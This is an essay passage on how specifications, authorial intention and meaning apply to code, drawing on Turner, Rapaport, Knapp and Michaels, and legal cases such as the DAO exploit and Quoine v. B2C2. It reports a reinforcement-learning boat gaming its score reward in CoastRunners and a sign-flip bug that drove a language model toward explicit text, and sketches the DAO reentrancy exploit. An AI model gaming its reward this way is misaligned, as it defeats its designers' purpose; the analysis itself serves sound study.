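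The idea is older than the philosophy of computer science. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he changes the list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whereas the shopper has to change what is in the basket. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he has bought margarine, he can't correct the mistake by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine".

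Anscombe described the shopper's error as a mistake in performance and the detective's as a mistake in judgment. Frost (2012) notes that philosophers usually explain this distinction by "direction of fit". The basket is supposed to fit the shopper's list, while the detective's list is supposed to fit the basket. *On the Notions of Specification and Implementation* (1993) cites Anscombe and applies the vocabulary of software engineering to the philosophy of action.

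Turner adds that a description can become a specification. Developers often use interviews and focus groups to build a theory of what their clients want, and they revise it whenever they find that they have misunderstood. Once the theory is stable, they adopt it as the specification and begin to judge the software by it. Turner, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, says the theory has then been "hardened into a rule".

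### When the specification is at fault

*A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) points out that specifications can be incorrect or unrealistic, and that developers sometimes revise them instead of the program. Even Turner's definition has a gap when both numbers are 0. Every number divides 0, so there is no *greatest* common divisor, and any output violates the condition. Python's built-in function returns 0. Few programmers would call that a bug, and most would add an exception to the definition.

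These cases seem to conflict with an account on which the specification stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Turner regards his definition as an idealisation. Developers may revise a specification because the system would cost too much or violate a physical law, or because the specification fails to express what the clients intended. In the last case, the developers are still applying a standard, but they are now judging the specification by the clients' intention.

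The encyclopedia arranges these standards in a hierarchy: intention, specification, algorithm, code, machine instructions and physical execution. Each level supplies the standard for the ones below it. In one of its examples, a client's intention is for a phone app to block annoying calls from call centres. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days and check each incoming call against it. If the update is weekly, a call centre that changes its number daily will still get through, and the client would have good reason to complain even if the code followed the specification exactly.

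Checking is hardest at the top of the hierarchy. Developers can use a proof to compare a program with a formula, and a test to compare a machine with a program. But verifying a specification against the clients' intentions would require access to their mental states, according to the encyclopedia. Developers usually ask the clients instead, and the answer is another description that may also need correcting.

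In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which, as in CoastRunners, it carries them out but still fails at the task it was supposed to accomplish.

### Several things called specifications

The word "specification" causes some of the difficulty. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found that it has various partly overlapping meanings, but no single agreed one that survives close scrutiny. They thought many practitioners and theorists made the confusion worse by wrongly assuming that a clear meaning existed.

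Model checking, a method of verifying software by searching through the states it can reach, uses "specification" in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a *property specification* describes behaviour that a program must have, while a *system specification* describes all the potential executions of an existing program. If a system specification misdescribes the program, engineers have reason to correct the description, so by Turner's test it is a theory rather than a specification.

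Computer scientists have also disagreed about whether a computer should be able to run a specification. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, argued that it should, because users could then see immediately how the future software would behave and judge whether they wanted it. He was answering Hayes and Jones, who objected that this would restrict what specifications can express and could make implementations worse. Turner's definition of the greatest common divisor illustrates their first objection. It identifies the number without giving a procedure for finding it, and its last clause ranges over infinitely many values of w.

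*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) treats programs and specifications as the same kind of mathematical object. On this theory, the ordinary distinction between them means that the program refines the specification, roughly by meeting all its requirements in a form that a machine can carry out. Neither is correct or incorrect by itself. This agrees with Turner that correctness is relative, but it leaves out his notion of authority. If the refinement fails, the mathematics can show the mismatch but can't determine which object to change, because that depends on the role people gave to each.

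Turner's test concerns a description's role, not its form, so a specification can be an English sentence, a logical formula or a piece of code. Even an ordinary program can serve as the specification of the machine that runs it, and the test also allows a reward function to be a specification for something else.

### Why a machine cannot define a language

Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, applies the same reasoning to whole languages. He argues that a physical machine's behavior does not determine, even in part, what code means. The philosopher Timothy Colburn had written that the statement A := 13 × 74 is ambiguous between an abstract instruction and a physical one, in which a memory location receives the result of physically computing 13 times 74.

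Turner thinks the view that a machine's behaviour fixes the meaning of its language has absurd consequences. The product of 13 and 74 is 962, but a faulty machine might store 16. On this view, 13 × 74 would then be 16, and a power cut could change what multiplication is. No one could call the machine faulty either, because an implementation that defined its own language would be correct whatever it did. Turner supports this with Kripke's point that a machine malfunctions only relative to the program its designer intended.

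Turner's argument rules out only a machine that defines a language merely by running. People can still agree to adopt an implementation as their standard, as Python programmers do with CPython. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who wrote that an implementation can serve as a formal definition, although Brooks called the disadvantages "formidable". If people adopt an implementation as their standard without reservation, it can't have a bug. Python's maintainers accept bug reports about CPython, so they must not defer to it completely.

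### Whose decision counts?

Turner also denies that agreement between a machine and a description is enough to make one an implementation of the other. He imagines a memory with two locations, left and right, each holding 0 or 1, and some stones that change colour with temperature. Let each colour stand for one state of the memory:

| Colour | Left | Right | Colour at temperature T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
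| Red | 0 | 0 | Blue |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | Blue |
| Green | 1 | 0 | Yellow |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | Yellow |

At temperature T1, the stones change as the memory would if it carried out the instruction "store 1 on the right". Three other temperatures match the other three instructions. If executing a program requires only matching changes, the sun executes one whenever it warms these stones.

Suppose a walker finds the stones and theorizes that they behave like a memory. If a stone turns the wrong colour, her theory is wrong. If she later decides to *use* the stones as a memory, the same colour change is a malfunction, because her intention toward the stones has changed, though the stones themselves have not.

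This seems to let anyone set a standard for a program. A stranger could adopt the definition of the greatest common divisor as the specification of OpenAI's reward line and complain that the line correctly returns 100 for 1,300 and 1,200 only by luck, since it returns 200 for 1,300 and 1,100, whose greatest common divisor is also 100. The complaint would be accurate, but OpenAI would have no reason to care. Turner holds that the relevant intentions are the maker's. In 2024 Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero objected that such accounts leave out other people with a say. Users, sellers and policymakers also influence what counts as correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and privacy law can forbid software that meets its specification. Whose intentions count hardly matters for CoastRunners, because the same people chose the reward and were disappointed by it.

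It is harder to say what OpenAI's team gave authority to in CoastRunners. Turner accepts Kripke's argument that nothing in a person's mental history settles whether they meant addition or quus, so he doesn't look for a specification's content in anyone's mind. The agreed rules of mathematics supply the content, and the person's intention only gives it authority. This works for common divisors, but there are no agreed rules for racing well, so OpenAI's team had no formula for that purpose that they could give authority to.

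### "Do A" and "To accomplish G, do A"

Rapaport argues, in response to Turner's book *Computational Artifacts* (2018), that one can study a program without reference to a goal. He contrasts two forms a program might have, "To accomplish G, do A" and "Do A", and defends the second. He grants that commercial programs have purposes but claims that the purpose is not part of the program.

One reason is that people can write programs for no purpose. Code that performs arbitrary, unrelated arithmetic on its input is still a program. Rapaport cites Daniel Dennett's remark that evolution can be an algorithm that produced us without being an algorithm *for* producing us. Similarly, speakers form most sentences to express thoughts, but one can study the sentences of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" without finding a thought behind them.

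Another reason is that a program's intended function can be hard to discover. Following Buechner's work on Kripke, Rapaport suggests that this may even be logically impossible. Suppose the last line of Turner's program were `write x` instead of `write y`. Given 18 and 12, it would write 12. The programmer may have mistyped or may have wanted the last number the program divided, and the code would be the same in both cases. If the purpose were part of the program, someone could read all the code and still not know which program it was.

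Rapaport also considers an apparent counterexample to his view. His wife opened a restaurant and wrote him detailed instructions for the morning's paperwork and banking. The instructions had gaps, and he needed to know the purpose of each task to fill them. He concludes that she had given him only the sketch of an algorithm, and that he would not have needed to know its purpose if every detail had been included. This is close to the no-gap view, since he treats purpose as useful only for interpreting incomplete instructions.

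Rapaport looks to a program's internal workings, rather than its purpose, to identify it. Karel the Robot, a teaching language, has an instruction to turn left but none to turn right, so programmers define `turnright` as three left turns. The name doesn't give the procedure the meaning of the English words, and Karel actually rotates 270 degrees to the left. But within the program, `turnright` has a definite meaning in terms of simpler instructions.

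The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Mark Sprevak. A program that adds Arabic numerals and one that adds Roman numerals both perform addition, but a reader can't always establish this from the code without interpreting the symbols as numbers. Rapaport can answer that these are two programs for one function, and that only the interpretation connects them. Nicola Angius and Primiero offer a formal test of sameness that doesn't mention goals either. Under this test, two programs are identical if each can match the other's transitions step by step.

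Turner and Rapaport also disagree about implementation, though partly because they use "semantics" differently. Turner took Rapaport to hold that an implementation defines what a language means. Rapaport replies that he meant only that people can understand one thing through another they already understand. Someone whose programming language has lists but no sets can understand sets as lists. Turner objects that the rules for sets determine whether the lists are a correct implementation. {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set, so software that treated them as different because the lists differ would be wrong. Rapaport accepts that the lists must preserve the rules for sets, but he is explaining how people understand a system, while Turner wants to know what makes it correct.

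### Can a program be incorrect without a purpose?

Rapaport's examples show that people can write, identify and run a program without knowing any purpose for it, but none of them is a purposeless program with a bug. If someone writes arbitrary arithmetic for no reason, a computer may execute it wrongly, but there is no standard by which the program itself could be wrong. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) quotes Gary McGraw's remark that a system without a specification "cannot be wrong, it can only be surprising".

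The philosopher Peter Suber argued in 1988 that nobody could assess whether a program is correct without considering its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rapaport replies that goals may help a person understand a program but that a computer doesn't need them to execute it. That is true, but Suber's point was about correctness, not execution. Rapaport describes a program that "incorrectly" computes g, and he can use that word, even in quotation marks, only because somebody intended the program to compute f.

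Turner's side, however, shows only that a program can't be incorrect unless someone holds it to a specification. The program doesn't also have to be meant to bring about some further result in the world. A teacher can set the greatest common divisor as an exercise, have no use for the answer, and still mark a program wrong because it doesn't match the formula. A reversed subtraction in the CoastRunners reward would have been incorrect in this sense, whereas the actual reward was wrong only because it didn't serve its purpose.

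Turner's work doesn't support the argument from error, because it separates that standard from the code's *meaning*. *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts* warns against confusing the semantics a program inherits from its language with an external specification of what it is supposed to do. Turner classes programs with kettles and other technical artifacts, which have both a structure and a function. Boiling water is part of what makes something a kettle, so a kettle that can't do it is defective, and we can find this out without interpreting the kettle. On Turner's account, OpenAI's reward could fail its makers' standard even if its code meant only a subtraction.

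## If a text means what its author intended, what does a reward function mean?

The argument from error supports a conclusion about meaning only if what designers want is part of what their code means. A theory from literary criticism seems to supply that premise. According to the *identity thesis*, a text's meaning is identical to what its author intended by it. OpenAI's team intended to train a boat that races well, so perhaps their reward meant "race well", regardless of what it computed.

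### The identity thesis

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argue in their 1982 essay *Against Theory* that a text means what its author intended. They imagine a walker on a beach who watches a wave recede and finds lines by Wordsworth in the sand. The walker might conclude that somebody wrote them, perhaps the sea itself or the poet's ghost. But if the water made the marks by accident, Knapp and Michaels think the marks only resemble words and mean nothing. In their view, anyone who reads the marks as a poem already assumes that somebody meant something by them.

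Other readers have different intuitions about the beach. In *Against Confusion*, the AI researcher Jerry Hobbs (1988) argues that accidental marks would still be words, since otherwise there would be nothing remarkable about them. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, a largely sympathetic essay, notes that you could still translate the lines for a French friend, though a careful translator might tell her what they *would* mean.

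A better argument for the thesis starts from disagreement. Knapp and Michaels (2005), in *Not a Matter of Interpretation*, discuss the sentence "I took the boat out on the bay". The dictionary entry for "bay" includes a body of water and a reddish-brown horse, and gives no reason to prefer either. The word "boat" doesn't decide the matter, because someone strapping a dinghy to a horse could say the same sentence and mean the horse. The context only provides evidence of what the speaker means. In general terms:

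1. People who disagree about a text's meaning each think the other is mistaken, so there must be something for them to be mistaken about.
2. It can't be what the words mean in the language, because a dictionary would settle that, and it often allows both readings.
3. It can't be how the text strikes each reader, because people with different reactions don't contradict each other.
4. That leaves what the author meant.

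Knapp and Michaels add that even the language a text is in depends on its author. They imagine Schmenglish, which looks just like English but gives the words different meanings. To know whether a text is in English or Schmenglish, a reader has to know which rules its author was following.

Step 4 assumes that the list of alternatives is complete. The legal philosopher Jeffrey Goldsworthy proposed another alternative, that an utterance means what the evidence readily available to its audience suggests the speaker intended. This resembles Grimmelmann's ordinary functional meaning, which depends on what reasonable programmers would expect. Knapp and Michaels object that different listeners have different evidence. If Bob recognises a remark as a joke and Joe takes it for an insult, Goldsworthy's view implies that the remark means both, and he accepts this.

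Legal scholars have defended the identity thesis too. Stanley Fish (2021), in *Commentary*, imagines overhearing "You have no consideration" in the corridor of a law firm. The speaker could be a lawyer telling a client that he has no contract because neither side offered the other anything in exchange, or the remark could be part of a quarrel between two lawyers who are married to each other. Fish denies that the listener first identifies a neutral meaning and then adapts it to the situation.

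Larry Alexander and Saikrishna Prakash argued in 2004 that nobody can interpret a text without referring to an author's intention. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *Word Meaning in Legal Interpretation*, reports one of their examples. Some people find marks on the ground shaped like the letters c, a and t, and debate whether the marks mean a tabby, any feline or a jazz musician. They then learn that water dripping off a building made the marks. Alexander and Prakash think the debate should end there, because marks without an author have no meaning.

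### Is a reward function a text?

Suppose the wave had left `reward = score_now - score_before` in the sand. Under the identity thesis, the marks would only look like code. But if someone typed them into a computer, a current score of 1,300 and a previous score of 1,200 would still give a reward of 100, and training would go as it did for OpenAI. So what a machine does with code can't be the code's meaning in Knapp and Michaels's sense.

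In *Reply to Suther and Bewes*, part of an exchange with the critics Timothy Bewes and Jensen Suther that began in December 2025, Michaels describes a film camera pointed at the poem on the beach. The camera has no knowledge of English or Wordsworth, so it records the marks without reading them. In the same way, a Python interpreter executes the reward line without reading it.

The CoastRunners reward code is part of a mechanism, but it is also a text with a meaning, because a person wrote it in a programming language and other programmers can read it and misread it. The identity thesis also explains how a few characters that form a valid program in six languages can have a definite meaning, because their author was writing in one of those languages.

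The numbers a reward function outputs are harder to classify. *Against Theory* asks in passing whether computers can speak. Knapp and Michaels hold that there is no language without intention, so they reduce the question to whether computers can have intentions, which they don't claim to settle. Hobbs thought a pocket calculator refuted them. If he types 1129.35 − 959.47, it displays 169.88. Probably nobody who designed or made the calculator considered that problem, so he counts none of them as the author. He also thinks crediting the calculator with intentions would trivialise the word. Yet he could enter the figure on his tax return and be legally responsible for it. An intentionalist could reply that the designers meant the display to show the difference between *any* two numbers, and that a general intention covers cases they never thought of. The same reply would apply to a reward of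 100.

The idea that a text means what its author intended works less well when the reward function is a trained neural network. An algorithm set the network's internal numbers, and nobody meant anything by them, any more than the water meant anything by the stanza. The network therefore has effects but no meaning unless someone adopts it and means something by it. Alexander and Prakash allow people to do this with marks that someone else made, so developers who adopt a network as their reward might mean "whatever number this network gives".

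### Meaning something and hoping to achieve something

The two remaining possibilities are that the CoastRunners line means its designers' purpose or that it means only the computation they intended. The word "intended" seems to cover both, because OpenAI's team intended the line to output increases in score and also intended the boat to race.

Defenders of the identity thesis separate these intentions. As Sinnott-Armstrong reports, Alexander and Prakash distinguish the goal that legislators hope to reach by passing a law from the meaning they intend the law to have. The meaning may be a means to the goal. For example, a council might set a speed limit of 30 to reduce deaths. If drivers obey and the number of deaths stays the same, the council has missed its goal, but the law still means that the limit is 30.

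Michaels (2025), in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, says the same of conversation. A joke's meaning doesn't change if nobody laughs. In his later reply, he considers someone who tells a friend "You're looking better" to cheer them up, but the friend takes it as a criticism. The speaker failed to cheer up the friend but still meant the remark as support.

Fish applies the distinction to an employee, Mary. The partners in her firm, Smith and Jones, tell her to send some goods on the ship *Peerless*. There are two ships of that name, and each partner privately means a different one. The legal theorists Scott Soames and Richard Ekins think Mary can rely on what both partners want, which is for the firm to ship its goods efficiently. Fish agrees that this might be sensible, but he denies that it is interpretation, because Mary still doesn't know what the instruction means and has decided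 to act anyway. By the same reasoning, a programmer who replaced the CoastRunners score with a measure of progress along the track would be serving the team's purpose, not giving a better interpretation of the reward function they wrote.

The boundary between the meaning and the further aim is not always obvious. Hobbs replaces the single word "intention" with a hierarchy of goals, from "Sell this used car" at the top to "Use the word 'reliable' here" near the bottom. Michaels himself blurs the boundary when he says the question for any speaker is what she means by her words and why she is saying them. A car salesman could answer the "why" with any goal in Hobbs's hierarchy.

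One test is whether someone could understand the words completely without the goal being achieved. If so, the goal isn't part of what the words mean. A customer can understand everything the salesman says about the car and still not buy it, so selling the car isn't part of what he means. Similarly, a programmer who had never heard of CoastRunners could understand the reward line completely, and this wouldn't help produce a boat that races. By this test, the reward line's meaning includes the increase in score but not the race.

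### The sign flip at OpenAI

In CoastRunners the actual and intended computations were the same. They came apart in an accident that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The researchers were training a language model to continue passages of text in ways that people would prefer. People compared sample continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. The full reward for continuing a passage x with the text y was:

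R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the continuation under the model in training, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model. The second term penalizes drift from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the model in training can produce strings that score well but make no sense.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two flips presumably cancelled each other for that term, so training in effect maximised −r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)). The model still wrote fluent English, but training pushed it towards the lowest possible scores. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon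 wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

The identity thesis implies that the flipped code meant R. Whoever reorganised it presumably intended it to compute what it had computed before, and the change of sign was an accident. Hobbs gives a similar example from the *New York Times*, which meant to report that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a plaque but printed "plague". Hobbs argues that the misprint has a meaning of its own, because readers have to understand it before they can enjoy it. An intentionalist would say that the reporter's text was about a plaque and that the *g* was an accidental mark, not part of the text.

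| | Sign flip | CoastRunners |
|---|---|---|
| Actual computation | High numbers for text that people would rate low | The increase in score |
| Intended computation | High numbers for text that people would rate highly | The increase in score |
| Purpose | A model that writes what people prefer | A boat that races well |

By the identity thesis, the code in the sign-flip case is wrong because it doesn't compute what its author intended. The intended computation would also have served the purpose much better, so it's easy to confuse the two. They differ in CoastRunners. The team intended the line to give the increase in score, so by the identity thesis that is all it meant. The thesis seemed to support the purpose view, but here it gives the same answer as the no-gap view, though for a different reason.

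### Could the team have meant more?

The thesis allows a programmer to mean "win the race" by a subtraction. Wittgenstein asked whether he could say "bububu" and mean "If it doesn't rain I shall go for a walk", and expected the answer to be no. Michaels thinks he could, as long as it makes sense to the speaker. So OpenAI's team might have used the line as a private code for winning.

Their own account suggests otherwise. Clark and Amodei wrote that the team had *assumed* the score would reflect success in the race. The team seem to have meant the score itself and expected it to go along with success, since they would have needed no such assumption if "the score" had meant success in the race.

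In *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, Suther gives a better argument for connecting meaning to purpose. He accepts that meaning and intention are identical but denies that success is separate from them. He returns to Michaels's example of a joke. A person who intends to tell a joke intends more than to utter some words, and what counts as a joke depends partly on whether it is funny. If Michaels leaves this standard out of the intention, the intention can't explain what the person is doing. If he includes it, a joke that isn't funny fails by the speaker's own intention. Suther doesn't discuss code, but his argument also applies to reward functions. The team were trying to write a reward for a racing benchmark, and that description already includes a standard that circling in a lagoon fails to meet.

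A fair-minded intentionalist might think the argument is half right, since a listener who doesn't realise that a remark is a joke has misunderstood it.

Being a joke is therefore part of what the speaker meant. Similarly, someone who read the reward line without realising that training would push its output up, not down, would miss something its authors meant. But a listener who recognises the joke has understood it, even if they don't laugh. Michaels compares this to sincerely saying something false, which is a failure but doesn't change what the person said. Suther's argument explains why "faulty" is a fair word for the reward, but it doesn't show that the line meant "race well".

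Bewes thinks the thesis gives intention too much weight. In *What if?*, he argues that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. He cites Toni Morrison, who found the history of Africans in the United States legible in Hemingway's fiction, whatever Hemingway intended. A follower of Bewes might say that circling the lagoon was legible in the CoastRunners reward before any boat did so. Michaels replies that readers can find things in a text that aren't part of its meaning. Someone who notices that an argument is false has seen something its author missed but hasn't discovered a second meaning. The lagoon strategy seems to be the same kind of discovery, since it follows from the reward and the game's layout together.

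### Can a programmer mean anything by anything?

Critics of the identity thesis object that it lets words mean whatever one likes. A programmer could type a minus sign and declare that it meant plus.

*Intentionalism and Texts with Too Many Authors* concedes part of this. Language is common property, so it is implausible that the first person to use a string of words gains authority over its meaning. The essay defends a narrower claim, that texts are like speech acts, which belong to the people who performed them even though anyone can reuse the words. A programmer's intention would then matter for that programmer's own code but would not affect what minus signs mean elsewhere.

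Programmers can't choose a meaning afterwards either. Knapp and Michaels treat an author's intention as a historical fact, so OpenAI's team could not have decided, after seeing the lagoon, that the line had always meant progress along the course. They also distinguish meaning from communication. Someone who speaks English to an audience that knows only French still means something, although the choice of language may be disastrous. We may hold a speaker responsible for a reasonable misunderstanding without accepting it as what the speaker meant. Similarly, a programmer who types minus may mean plus, but the computer will still subtract.

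### What the code means in its language

The philosopher H. P. Grice distinguished what a speaker means on a particular occasion from what a sentence means in the language. The flipped code could then have two meanings, because the programmer meant the original reward but the code means the flipped one in Python.

*This Is Not a Sentence* replies that sentence meaning exists only in theory, because in practice every meaningful use of language expresses someone's intention. That is arguable for English but hard to believe of Python, where `2 ** 3` gives 8 regardless of who typed it, or whether anyone did. An intentionalist can point out that the rules of Python also come from people's intentions. But those are the intentions of the community of Python programmers, and the thesis is about the intentions of the particular text's author.

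Sinnott-Armstrong defends a similar distinction against Alexander and Prakash. He imagines that lightning strikes a tree at a crossroads and leaves marks that spell "STOP". Drivers begin to stop there, and after some years others rely on them to do so. When one driver goes through without stopping and causes a crash, a court orders him to pay damages. The marks mean "stop" in English although they have no author. Alexander and Prakash could answer that the drivers must be imagining an author. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that drivers could work out what an imaginary author would have meant only if they already knew what the marks mean in English.

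He also uses one of their own examples against them. Mrs. Malaprop asks for the "autobahn" next to the sofa, and her hosts, knowing what she means, move the ottoman. Alexander and Prakash take this to show that her intention fixes the meaning. But she has made a mistake only if "autobahn" still means a German motorway. Likewise, if the code with the flipped sign meant what the programmer intended, there would be nothing in it to correct. Grimmelmann drew the same conclusion from his octagon program. The sign flip is therefore easier to explain if we distinguish what the code computes from what the programmer meant by it.

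But they don't help the purpose view. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees with his opponents that a legislator's goal is distinct from the meaning the legislator intends. Neither the speaker's meaning nor the word meaning of the CoastRunners line includes a race.

Sinnott-Armstrong and his opponents differ more over which meaning should count in practice. Suppose Mrs. Malaprop becomes queen and bans "autobahns" when she means ottomans, and a subject who has read the law buys an ottoman. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it would be unfair to convict him, because citizens have to rely on the public meaning of the words. Programmers who reuse a colleague's reward function similarly depend on its public meaning.

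Alexander and Prakash can accept that verdict without giving up their thesis, because they distinguish a law's *actual* meaning from its *authoritative* meaning. The actual meaning is what the lawmakers intended. The authoritative meaning is the meaning a court gives the law, which can differ if the rules forbid judges to consider some of the evidence, such as records of the debates. Confusingly, the "actual meaning" of the flipped code would be the intended computation, although what the computer did with the code had authority over the training run. A Python interpreter follows an extreme version of a rule against considering evidence, since it ignores even a comment in which the programmer explains what the next line is for. Unlike the interpreter, though, a judge who can't look at the debates is still trying to work out what somebody meant.

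## How have courts and users decided what disputed code means?

Courts and users have sometimes had to choose between what a program did and what its makers wanted, usually because someone had profited from the difference. They haven't always made the same choice. Grimmelmann introduces the problem with a criminal conviction and a typing error.

### A worm and a typing error

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It got into thousands of machines, partly through flaws in two common programs: sendmail, which delivers email, and finger, which gives out basic information about a computer's users. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of accessing computers without authorisation. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).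 The court reasoned that Morris had found holes in the programs that gave him a "special and unauthorized access route", rather than using them to send mail or look anyone up.

Sendmail let the worm in under its literal functional meaning, but not under its ordinary functional meaning. Grimmelmann thinks the court chose the ordinary meaning because Congress wanted to deter people from exploiting bugs.

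Grimmelmann's other example is a hypothetical typo in robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell search engines which directories not to index. Those lines should begin with "Disallow", but an owner types "Dsallow". Anyone who opens the file can see what the owner wanted, yet Grimmelmann says search engines are free to index the directory, because it would be unreasonable to expect every operator to write software that recognises every possible misspelling. Google's published software for reading these files does accept a few common misspellings, such as "disalow", but only those on a fixed list.

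In both examples the code contained a mistake. *Kennison v Daire* (1986), an Australian case that Grimmelmann cites in a footnote, is closer to CoastRunners. A man closed his bank account, kept the card and withdrew $200 from an offline cash machine, which the bank had programmed to pay anyone with a card and the right PIN when it couldn't check accounts. The actual computation therefore matched the intended one. The High Court still upheld his conviction for larceny, because the bank had never consented to pay people who had no account. The judges held that a machine could not give the bank's consent, so they didn't need to find a second meaning in the program.

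### The DAO

Lawrence Lessig popularised the slogan "code is law" in 1999 to argue that software regulates behaviour much as law does. Users of blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, used it to defend whatever the code permits as legitimate. Grimmelmann objects that if a program means whatever it does, the slogan becomes "bug is law".

The defence had its best-known test in 2016 with The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in a few months, according to Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*. The organisers in effect wrote the no-gap view into the fund's terms, which the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* quotes. The terms ruled out any obligation beyond those in the code and gave the code priority over any conflicting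 description of the fund.

In simplified form, the withdrawal code did this:

```
amount = balance[user]
send(user, amount)
balance[user] = 0
```

On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs as soon as the ether arrives. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal. The third line had not yet run, so the recorded balance was unchanged and the contract paid the same amount again. With a balance of 100, thirty nested requests would yield 3,000. Swapping the last two lines prevents these repeat payments. Like the boat in the lagoon, the attacker returned to the starting point after each round with a gain. But the DAO's programmers had not meant the code to pay anyone twice, so the code failed to carry out the computation they intended, as well as defeating their purpose.

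The project's leaders knew about this type of bug. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, one of them announced on 12 June that it put no DAO funds at risk. Five days later the attacker drained about $50 million. Nobody could alter the contract in time, because a change required two weeks' consensus among the participants.

In an open letter reproduced by Financial Cryptography, someone writing as the attacker quoted the fund's terms and argued that reversing the withdrawals would amount to seizing legitimately acquired property. Nobody has established who wrote it. Some people who had lost money agreed with the conclusion. Ou, in *Contracts, Code, and Complexity*, preferred to let the "hacker" keep the ether. Ou had bought DAO tokens knowing they might lose value, but had not agreed to let third parties decide disputes.

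In an informal vote, more than 85 percent of the participating ether favoured returning the investors' money through a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that is incompatible with the old ones. In July 2016 the fork moved the DAO's ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. Some dissenters kept running the old rules under the name Ethereum Classic. Its ledger shares Ethereum's history up to the fork, but still includes the attacker's withdrawals.

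### Are all smart contracts ambiguous?

Grimmelmann concludes from such episodes that every smart contract is ambiguous, however precise its code ("All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous," 2019). Like a Python program, a smart contract has definite effects only under rules that a community has agreed on, and its users can switch to software with different rules or fail to agree.

The DAO's terms identified the controlling code by its address on "the Ethereum blockchain". After July 2016 that phrase could refer to either of two blockchains, and the terms gave no way to choose between them.

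One could object that the fork overrode the withdrawal code rather than reinterpreting it. The code had paid the attacker in June under rules that everyone accepted at the time, and the fork later moved the ether by a special exception. If a parliament cancels a debt, nobody concludes that the loan agreement was unclear. In the DAO's case, this objection seems right about the three lines of code. It is less convincing about the contract as a whole, which was supposed to let the code alone decide who owned the ether. The contract could not do this, because the people running Ethereum were able to overrule the code.

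A later episode fits Grimmelmann's argument better. In January 2019 Ethereum's developers postponed an upgrade shortly before it was due. A security firm had noticed that making certain operations cheaper would expose some existing contracts to repeated withdrawals like those from the DAO. The upgrade would have changed what those contracts could do without changing their text, just as the move from Python 2 to Python 3 changed the result of a division.

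### Whose knowledge counts when algorithms trade?

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a different problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), because no human had decided to make the disputed trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an algorithm. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped its own program from receiving outside prices, and the exchange's order book emptied. Quoine's software then treated some customers' loans as under-secured and automatically bought ether for those customers with bitcoin, at the best price on offer.

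B2C2's offers were almost the only ones left. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the algorithm had too little market data, while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, about 250 times what the ether was worth. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

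Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, a doctrine under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. Neither algorithm knew anything, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority chose the programmer's because the algorithms were deterministic: they always gave the same output for the same input, so their behaviour reflected what the programmer had put into them. The majority therefore considered whether B2C2's programmer, at any time from writing the program to the trades, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and meant to take advantage of that. He had set the price to protect B2C2 and hadn't foreseen these events. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine had broken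 its contract by reversing the trades.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and had no doubt that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error. His test resembles Grimmelmann's ordinary functional meaning, since both depend on how reasonable people would interpret the result. The majority's test is closer to intentionalism, but it considers the intention of the party who gained rather than of those whose system had failed.

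### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading platform that ran on smart contracts and lent cryptocurrency against collateral. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of its token, MNGO. The platform valued his holdings at the inflated price, and he used them as collateral to withdraw about $110 million. He called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud.

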